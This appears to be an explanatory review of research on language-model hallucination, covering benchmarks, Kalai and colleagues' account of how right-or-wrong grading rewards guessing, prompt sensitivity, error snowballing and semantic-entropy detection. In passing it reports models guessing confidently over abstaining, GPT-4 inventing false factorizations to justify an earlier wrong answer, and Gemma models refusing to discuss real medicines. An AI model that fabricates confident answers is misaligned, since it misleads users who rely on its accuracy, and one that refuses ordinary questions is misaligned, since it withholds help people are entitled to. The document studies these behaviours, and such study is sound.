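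LongWiki tests long answers with 250 prompts. It splits answers into claims, much as FActScore does, but also counts the supported claims in each answer, up to a target of 32. Combining this count with precision can change how models rank. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Qwen2.5-14B (65.2% to 52.8%), but Qwen had the higher combined score (60.1 to 58.5) because it supplied more supported claims. Counting supported claims discourages very short answers, but it wouldn't catch the omission in the Mary I biography, because 32 minor facts would meet the target as well as 32 important ones.

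NonExistentRefusal tests whether a model recognizes that it can't know the answer. Bang and colleagues made up names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real ones, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. They asked the tested models about each name in one of ten phrasings, such as "Can you describe...?", and the main reported rates combine the phrasings. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the generated ones as real, compared with 11% and 2% for Llama-3.1-405B. A low rate doesn't always mean that the model recognized the names as invented. For example, the Gemma models refused to discuss any of the made-up medicines, but they also refuse to discuss real ones.

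### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues offer a general explanation for these errors in two parts. The first is about pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the second is about post-training, in which developers turn that model into an assistant.

The pretraining part compares writing a statement with classifying one. Suppose someone assembles a test in which half the items are valid statements from the kind of text the model learns from, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each item as valid or an error. A language model can take this test because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

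$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text falls above the cutoff and how often the model's own text does.

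The bound holds because both kinds of mislabelling lead to errors in what the model writes. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above the cutoff, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels valid statements as errors, some share of real text falls below the cutoff, and when $\delta$ is small, about the same share of the model's own text must fall there too. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that share, so the rest must be errors.

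Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. A person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and a model can't identify the correct one if it wasn't in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same researchers, proved an earlier version of this result that didn't include prompts or "I don't know" answers.

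The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text does contain them, and they make hallucination worse. The proof also covers quite different kinds of error. When someone asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, as one would expect from guessing. A misconception copied from the training text is more likely to persist when the question is repeated.

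### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this. On a right-or-wrong test, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. The exception was WildBench, where a judge model marks answers from 1 to 10, but they think "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

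They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the prompt. If the model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, each error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the preprint has 2 here, but its formula gives 3). An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q - 3(1-q)$ points on average, which is above zero only if $q$ is above 0.75.

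Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 54 − 18 = 36 |

Model A has higher accuracy, but model B has a much higher penalized score. Suppose that B gives the same answers as A but withholds 40 guesses, of which 6 would have been right and 34 wrong, a 15% success rate. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks B lower for withholding them. Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.18 points per error, puts B ahead.

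### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that match their training text well, while some writers argue that it is inevitable in general. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be very limited as a language model, but it shows that avoiding hallucination is logically possible.

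In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with better knowledge or web search, because some questions have no available answer. Search reduces hallucinations, but when it fails to settle a question, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

The claim about incentives is harder to assess. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment showing that hallucinations fall when the grading changes. The SimpleQA results suggest that benchmarks aren't the only influence on how often models abstain. In 2024 GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku on 75%, although their developers presumably cared about many of the same leaderboards. Human ratings may also matter, and changing the benchmarks would not affect them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)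 points out that raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings pick up the preference.

A model that abstained on every SimpleQA question would score 0 with a penalty of 1, which beats all four models in the table above, so anyone who reports a penalized score should report accuracy too. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) accepts that the rule is right for a rational test-taker, but argues that penalties can fail in training because a model adjusts its behaviour only a little at a time. If it learns to abstain nearly always, it has almost no answers left to learn from, and the term that normally keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour may not bring it back. This objection does not apply to using penalties to score finished models.

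The theory of Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover misreadings. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't count this answer as an error. A model could also be very confident in such an answer, and then a 75% confidence threshold wouldn't stop it.

### Rates in 2026

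Newer independent tests do penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its index, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50%. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above 0.

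Scores have risen a lot since then. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44 at high reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43 at maximum effort, with a fallback setting that presumably lets another model take over some prompts. The benchmark is now at version 1.1, so changes to the test could explain part of the rise.

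Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the index works the same way in 2026 as it did in 2025, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave only a partial answer on the remaining 9%. The questions are difficult, and the error rate would be lower on everyday ones.

The company's separate "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. In the example above, model A's rate would be 100% and model B's 13%. HalluLens divides wrong answers by the questions attempted, which gives 40% and 10%. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.1's rate would be about 73% on the company's measure and 26% on HalluLens's.

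More knowledgeable models don't always guess less. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at 28%, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In spring 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* described GPT-5.5 as more knowledgeable than its peers but also more often wrong and less likely to admit ignorance. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest hallucination rate in the current table, 1%, presumably because it declines to answer almost every question.

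## How missing knowledge and misreading make answers vary with wording

Most of the error rates above come from asking each question in one wording. If a second wording changes the answer, the model may have read it as a different question, or it may have guessed both times because it doesn't know the answer. Misreading and guessing affect the statistics differently, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

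### One question in five wordings

Suppose builders spent six years on the Aldmoor Bridge, which is 640 metres long. (The bridge and all the numbers in this example are invented.) A user wants to know how many years the work took. All five wordings below can mean that, but a model could misread some of them as questions about the bridge's length in metres. The model answers correctly 90% of the time when it reads the question as intended, and never when it misreads it.

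| Wording | Chance of the intended reading | Chance of a correct answer | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many years did builders spend on the Aldmoor Bridge? | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0900 |
| How many years did it take to build the Aldmoor Bridge? | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0900 |
| How long did the Aldmoor Bridge take to build? | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1539 |
| How long was the Aldmoor Bridge in the building? | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.2484 |
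| How long was the Aldmoor Bridge project? | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2475 |

Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and use each wording equally often. The mean score is 0.72. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W])$$

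Here $Y$ is the score and $W$ is the wording. The within-wording part is the average of the table's last column, 0.1660. The between-wording part measures how widely the five chances of a correct answer spread around 0.72. It is 0.0356, or about 18% of the total.

On average, the model misreads the question 20% of the time and answers wrongly another 8% of the time despite reading it correctly. Misreading therefore causes 20 of the 28 percentage points of error, so the 18% figure is not its share of the errors. Most of the resulting variance is still within-wording, because the vaguer wordings produce the intended reading on some attempts and not on others. All of the between-wording variance in this example comes from misreading, since the model's knowledge is the same throughout.

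An experimenter who asks each wording only once can't separate the two parts. If she asks two different wordings once each, one answer will be right and the other wrong about 42% of the time. Most of that disagreement would occur even without changing the wording, since asking the same wording twice would give one right and one wrong answer 33% of the time. Asking one wording a thousand times doesn't help either. With the last wording in the table, it would give a very precise estimate of 0.45, far from 0.72.

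Greedy decoding changes the split, even with the same model and questions. Suppose every misreading produces the answer "640 metres", and that greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, a reasonable assumption for answers this short. The model then answers correctly under the first four wordings and gives "640 metres" under the last, where the misreading has probability 0.50 and the correct answer 0.45. The mean rises to 0.8 and the total variance falls to 0.16, but all of that variance is now between wordings, and the between-wordings variance is more than four times what it was before.

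### Guessing, agreement and the number of possible answers

Now suppose someone asks who designed the bridge, and the model has no idea. It reads every wording correctly and picks from twenty plausible names with equal probability. Agreement is the probability that two wordings get the same answer, whether or not it is correct. If two wordings give answer $a$ the probabilities $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(a)$, then

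$$A = \sum_a p_1(a)\,p_2(a)$$

When the wording doesn't change the probabilities of the answers, the chance that two wordings get the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the twenty names, this is 20 × (1/20)², or 5%. Asking the same wording twice also gives 5% agreement, so the 95% disagreement between wordings comes entirely from guessing.

If the experimenter instead lists four names and the model picks one at random, agreement rises to 25%. With a yes-or-no question it rises to 50%, although the model's knowledge is the same in all three cases.

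| What the model does | Agreement | Chance of being right | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among twenty names | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Guesses yes or no | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Always gives the same wrong name | 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the first three rows, which assume that the right answer is among the choices, agreement and the variance of the score rise together. This can happen because agreement measures whether answers match one another, while the score measures whether they are right. Guesses among twenty names differ a lot from one another, but nearly all of them are wrong, so the score hardly varies. Anyone reporting that free-form answers "vary more" therefore needs to specify whether the answers or the scores varied.

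With $k$ equally likely choices, one can correct the agreement $A$ for chance by computing $(A - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$, which is 0 for all three kinds of guessing. Real guesses are rarely uniform. A model that picks one of four options with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each has 52% agreement, and this preference need not reflect any knowledge.

The three different birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 are consistent with guessing. If a model is equally likely to pick any of 365 dates, two answers agree about 0.3% of the time. Three attempts are too few to show that DeepSeek-V3 guessed this way.

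The table's last row shows a persistent error. By either measure, a model that makes this kind of error looks as stable as one that consistently gives the right answer. So hallucination doesn't necessarily increase variance, and training a model on a falsehood could even reduce it.

### How a small change in the prompt reaches the output

These examples take the probabilities for each wording as given. Changing a few words can alter these probabilities because the model computes them from the prompt. It represents the prompt as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The resulting list at the last position, called the hidden state, determines the scores for the next token.

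Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how far a change in the hidden state can move the probability of a particular next token $y$. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two versions of a prompt produce, and let $\Delta h$ be the difference between them. For small differences,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top \Delta h$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the token's probability. The gradient, $\nabla_h$, measures how steeply the log-probability rises or falls as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists of numbers can't be larger than the product of their lengths, so, to the same approximation,

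$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \leq \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the length of $\Delta h$ grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. If the gradient's length were 0.01 in the late layers (an invented value), the bound would be 0.7, enough for the token's probability to double or halve.

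Liu and Chu compare this with an image classifier, whose middle layers pull pictures of the same class together. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which makes the models sensitive to wording. The measurements only partly support this. A high upper bound doesn't guarantee a large change in probability, and if $\Delta h$ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, the probability barely changes. The approximation also holds only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. For the image classifier, they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have done so for Llama, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Some of the growth in distance may therefore come from the vectors getting longer with depth, not from the prompts drifting apart.

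They also ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from another version, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap between versions in the correct answer's log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 12, and a gap of 0.73 means a factor of about 2. This confirms that the hidden state carries the difference between prompts. However, some reduction is almost guaranteed, since the model computes its output from the copied state, and the test can't show why the states differed.

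The 12 prompts in the main experiment are templates, which change the instruction and the layout but leave the question alone. Some end with "Answer:" and others don't, so a lower probability for the letter "B" may only mean that the model would have started with a few other words and reached "B" later. In a separate comparison, Liu and Chu had GPT-5.4 replace one to three words of each prompt with equivalents, which is closer to a true paraphrase. These changes usually moved the hidden state less than stray spaces and punctuation did, and typing errors moved it most. (They also compared swapping words with shifting their positions, but their main text and appendix report opposite results.)

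In nine of the eleven models, templates accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than questions did. A large effect on scores may still have little effect on answers, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. PromptSensiScore is a more direct measure: the average difference in correctness between pairs of prompts for the same question. It rose with the bound within each model family, although each family has only two or three models. With greedy decoding, the Aldmoor question would score 0.4, since 4 of the 10 pairs of wordings differ in correctness, while an error that persists across all wordings would score 0.

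All eleven models are small or old, with at most 4 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu look only at the next token. They measured how the prompt affects the hidden state and how that state affects the token's probability. The connection to missing knowledge is an inference, though a natural one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99% and another 1%, their scores differ by about 4.6, and a small change in the scores won't reverse their order. If it spreads its probability almost evenly over twenty names, almost any change can put a different name first. Misreading would need a different test that checks which question the model answered.

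### How an early mistake can shape the rest

In a longer answer, an early mistake can also lead to later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't easily answer in one step: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

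ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then justified that answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685 and 9677 is prime. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim alone in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So the models could often recognize these claims as false but had made them anyway, apparently to stay consistent with their initial wrong answers.

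The questions exaggerate the effect. Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that leans towards the wrong word fails nearly all of them. GPT-4 got only 16.6% right, while random guessing would get 50%. The follow-up questions have the opposite bias, because all the claims were false and a tendency to reply "No" would look like knowledge. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the error rate to 10% or less on the prime-number questions and to zero on the senator questions. The added sentence changes the instruction, not the question, but it shows that wording can determine whether a model commits to an answer before working it out. Many current models reason before replying by default.

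Min and colleagues suspected that early errors also cause later ones in biographies, which, like most long answers, don't argue for an opening "Yes" or "No". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o and the same 183 names. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model write the rest. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% over all the later sentences.

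GPT-4o's accuracy fell with length, from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Zhao and colleagues think the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when they split the same length between two parts.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model that wrongly says a number isn't prime needs a false factorization to support its answer, while a wrong birthday has little bearing on an account of the person's films. Snowballing should be strongest where later claims have to justify or build on earlier ones.

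### Do larger models snowball faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that missing knowledge and misreading make answers vary with wording. He had open models from three families, with up to 32 billion parameters, write long answers about people and other topics. A Claude model with web search split most of the answers into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. No human checked the labels.

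He then looked at pairs of neighbouring claims. To avoid simply comparing easy topics with hard ones, he kept only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. These are the results for the Qwen3 family, with the difference added:

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
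| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

"Faster" refers to the ratio, which rises with size. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, larger models make fewer errors after both supported and unsupported claims. The difference between the two error rates stays flat, so the ratio rises. If each claim depended only on the one before it, an error by the 8B model would raise the chance of error by 21 percentage points for the next claim, about 4 points for the one after that and 1 point for the third. The effect would fade quickly, adding about a quarter of an extra false claim per error in total. Under the same assumption, the correlation between neighbouring claims is 0.21. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.1 for GPT-4o, using a method that removes differences between whole answers.

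Chakrabarti's other scaling result has a similar problem. He reports that the relative rise in errors from the start to the end of an answer grows by up to 39 times with scale, from 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B to 229.6% for Qwen3-32B on biographies. But the smaller model was already wrong on about 90% of its claims at the start, so its error rate could have risen by at most about 11%. On the larger set of general topics, the error rate rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest model and from 11% to about 28% in the largest, so the largest model was still more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the start.

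Neighbouring errors might also cluster because a model knows one part of a subject and not another. To show that something in the generation process causes them, Chakrabarti compares each model $M$ with a larger reference model $O$ from the same family. For each possible next token, he takes the difference in log-probability, $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$, and splits its average square:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

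The average difference, $\mathbb{E}[\delta]$, measures how far the model is from the reference overall. The variance, called risk, measures how unevenly the model and reference disagree from token to token. Both terms shrink as models grow, but risk shrinks more slowly, so its share of the total rises from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

The intervention adjusted the smaller model's probabilities at points where the reference model gave a token a high probability and the smaller model gave it too low a one. This reduced the variance of $\delta$ while keeping its average fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Increasing the variance didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

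These results are best cases because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model afterwards. Four of the six models also had only 20 to 23 answers each. It is also unclear how much the results show about snowballing. The adjustment suppresses tokens to which a more knowledgeable reference model assigns far lower probability, which should remove false statements whether or not an earlier error caused them. Chakrabarti replies that holding the average fixed avoids leaking the reference model's answer, but the adjustment still uses that model's probability estimates for every candidate token.

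A second version acted only between two unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But he had selected cases where the second claim was unsupported, so sampling again without the intervention would also have removed some of those claims, perhaps about half for the 8B model, judging by the table above.

Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a detection method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. He expected it to miss later errors, because a model's uncertainty spikes at the first unsupported claim and falls most of the way back within about a token. He drew 25 answers to each prompt and recorded whether each one supported, contradicted or was neutral towards the claim being tested. Scores were 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer.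 These later claims were also nearly four times as common as first ones, though the ratio ranged from six in the smallest model to about two in the 8B model.

Chakrabarti overstates the problem when he calls the detector blind to these later errors. A lower score is still useful if supported claims score even lower, and he doesn't report their scores. A detail can also score low because it is obscure. If none of the 25 answers mentions it, all of them are neutral and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all agreed with it.

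He ran all the models with thinking mode off, which may matter a good deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. The task is arithmetic, so the result may not apply to facts in a biography.

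A user can also supply the first mistake. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers either in the user's message ("I think the correct answer is...") or in the model's earlier replies. Performance fell by 38% on maths problems and 40% on coding problems for a group of models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A question with a guess added isn't a paraphrase of the original, but people often include guesses in their questions.

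None of these experiments tracked the effect of a true paraphrase through a long answer. Liu and Chu reworded prompts but examined only the next token, while Chakrabarti examined whole answers but didn't reword the prompts. A paraphrase could plausibly change an early claim, which then changes later ones, but this remains an inference. Testing it would require several paraphrases of each prompt, repeated sampled answers to each, and a label for every claim in the order it appears.

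## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

The calculations for the Aldmoor Bridge assumed that someone could tell when two answers were the same. This is harder with free-form answers because they rarely match word for word. "It took six years" and "Builders spent six years on it" agree, but software that compares exact text would count them as different. Semantic entropy is a score meant to count only differences in meaning. Researchers use it mainly to flag answers that are likely to be false.

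### Why token probabilities aren't enough

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A low probability can mean that the answer is a bad guess, but it can also mean that the model had several ways to say the same thing. If the model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", neither sentence gets a very high probability, even though both give the same answer.

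Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the outcomes become closer to equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over the exact texts is still 0.94, even though the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

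Length causes a separate problem because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Long answers therefore tend to have low probabilities whatever they mean. A common fix is to average the log-probability per token, but Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification.

### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues refined the 2023 method in their *Nature* paper. Their version has three steps:

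1. Ask the model the same question ten times in identical words, at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers by meaning. An answer joins an existing group if it and the group's first member entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$ and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The standard version estimates $p(c)$ from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A "discrete" version, which performed about as well, uses the group's share of the ten answers instead, so it also works with models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

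Suppose six of the ten answers date a bridge to 1911, three to 1913 and one to 1921. The discrete version gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.898 nats. If no two of the ten answers have exactly the same wording, an entropy over exact texts can't distinguish this case from full agreement or full disagreement:

| Ten differently worded answers | Semantic entropy | Entropy over exact texts |
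|---|---|---|
| All with one meaning | 0 | 2.303 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.898 | 2.303 |
| All with different meanings | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The entailment check needs the question as well as the answers, because an answer such as "Paris" doesn't state anything on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used a small entailment classifier and compared its decisions with their own labels for 300 answers. The classifier matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, in which the model answers from a passage. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead for sentence-length answers.

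Requiring entailment in both directions can cause false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes said 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers formed two groups and the method flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy also depends on the number of possible answers. Answers to a yes-or-no question normally fall into two groups, so their semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693. A model that chooses "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, therefore gets a lower score than the model above, which answered 1911 most often. A single cut-off for every question will miss some pure guesses on yes-or-no questions while flagging milder disagreement on open ones.

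### The 2023 and 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic problems). They used six models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral 7B Instruct. They prompted the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Each model also gave an extra answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 compared with the reference answer. Each detector then predicted whether this answer was wrong.

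Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. These are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after seeing its other attempts | 0.698 |
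| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the exact texts | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on hidden states and correctness labels | 0.687 |

In the 2023 experiments with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, which means it ranked about four in five pairs correctly. Simply counting the groups scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten answers contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right.

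Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds of error. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the other methods may have been poor detectors and the team had withheld the supporting passages from the datasets partly to induce confabulations. Some SQuAD questions are presumably ambiguous without their passage, so some of the disagreement between answers could also come from misreading the question.

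Longer answers needed a different procedure because a regenerated sentence in a biography may describe the person's job instead of their family, and this difference doesn't show whether either description is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, software wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the questions. This method had a higher AUROC than both baselines, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system rejected more than the most doubtful 20%. Most of the method's mistakes came from the generated questions, which didn't always target the claim. Including the original claim helped to catch cases where GPT-4 had interpreted a question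 quite differently from the context it came from.

### Fewer samples, or none

Generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute, but using fewer makes the discrete score very crude. With two answers, it can only be 0 or 0.693. In the bridge example, two answers would match 46% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0 even though the true value is 0.898.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace the raw count with a Bayesian estimate. It starts from a prior belief about how the model might divide its probability among the possible meanings, then updates that belief with each answer. Suppose there are three possible meanings and every division among them is equally likely under the prior. The expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any answers, 0.78 after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten. Raw counts would give an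 entropy of zero after two matching answers, even though two answers are weak evidence.

The full method uses 200 training questions to learn how many meanings to expect. It also uses token probabilities, so even one answer can be informative. If the model wrote "Paris" with probability 0.95, the Paris group must have a probability of at least 0.95, and with three possible meanings the entropy can't be above 0.23. The software keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more answers.

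On average, the Bayesian estimate matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators with 59% of the samples. The gains were largest with few sampled answers. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it scored 0.737 with two answers, against 0.670 for the discrete version, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five. However, for a newer Mistral model on SQuAD, it scored 0.667 with two answers, lower than the 0.698 for the log-probability of a single answer.

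Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided repeated sampling at detection time by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. They sampled ten answers to each question, labelled the semantic entropy as high or low, and trained the probe to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. This training requires no reference answers. The probe can also use the hidden state from just before the model writes its first token, with slightly lower performance.

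To check what the probe was detecting, the researchers added the supporting passages back to TriviaQA. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy also fell, even though its training data had no such passages. On question sets they hadn't been trained on, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but still did worse than full sampling.

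On BioASQ, probes predicted semantic entropy very well, even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy. A probe could do well there by recognizing the type of question, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

### Regrading the detectors

A detector's AUROC also depends on how the experimenters decide which answers are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with a GPT-4o mini judge, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These are average AUROCs over three question sets:

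| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

(Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, and Eigenscore measures how much hidden states differ across sampled answers.)

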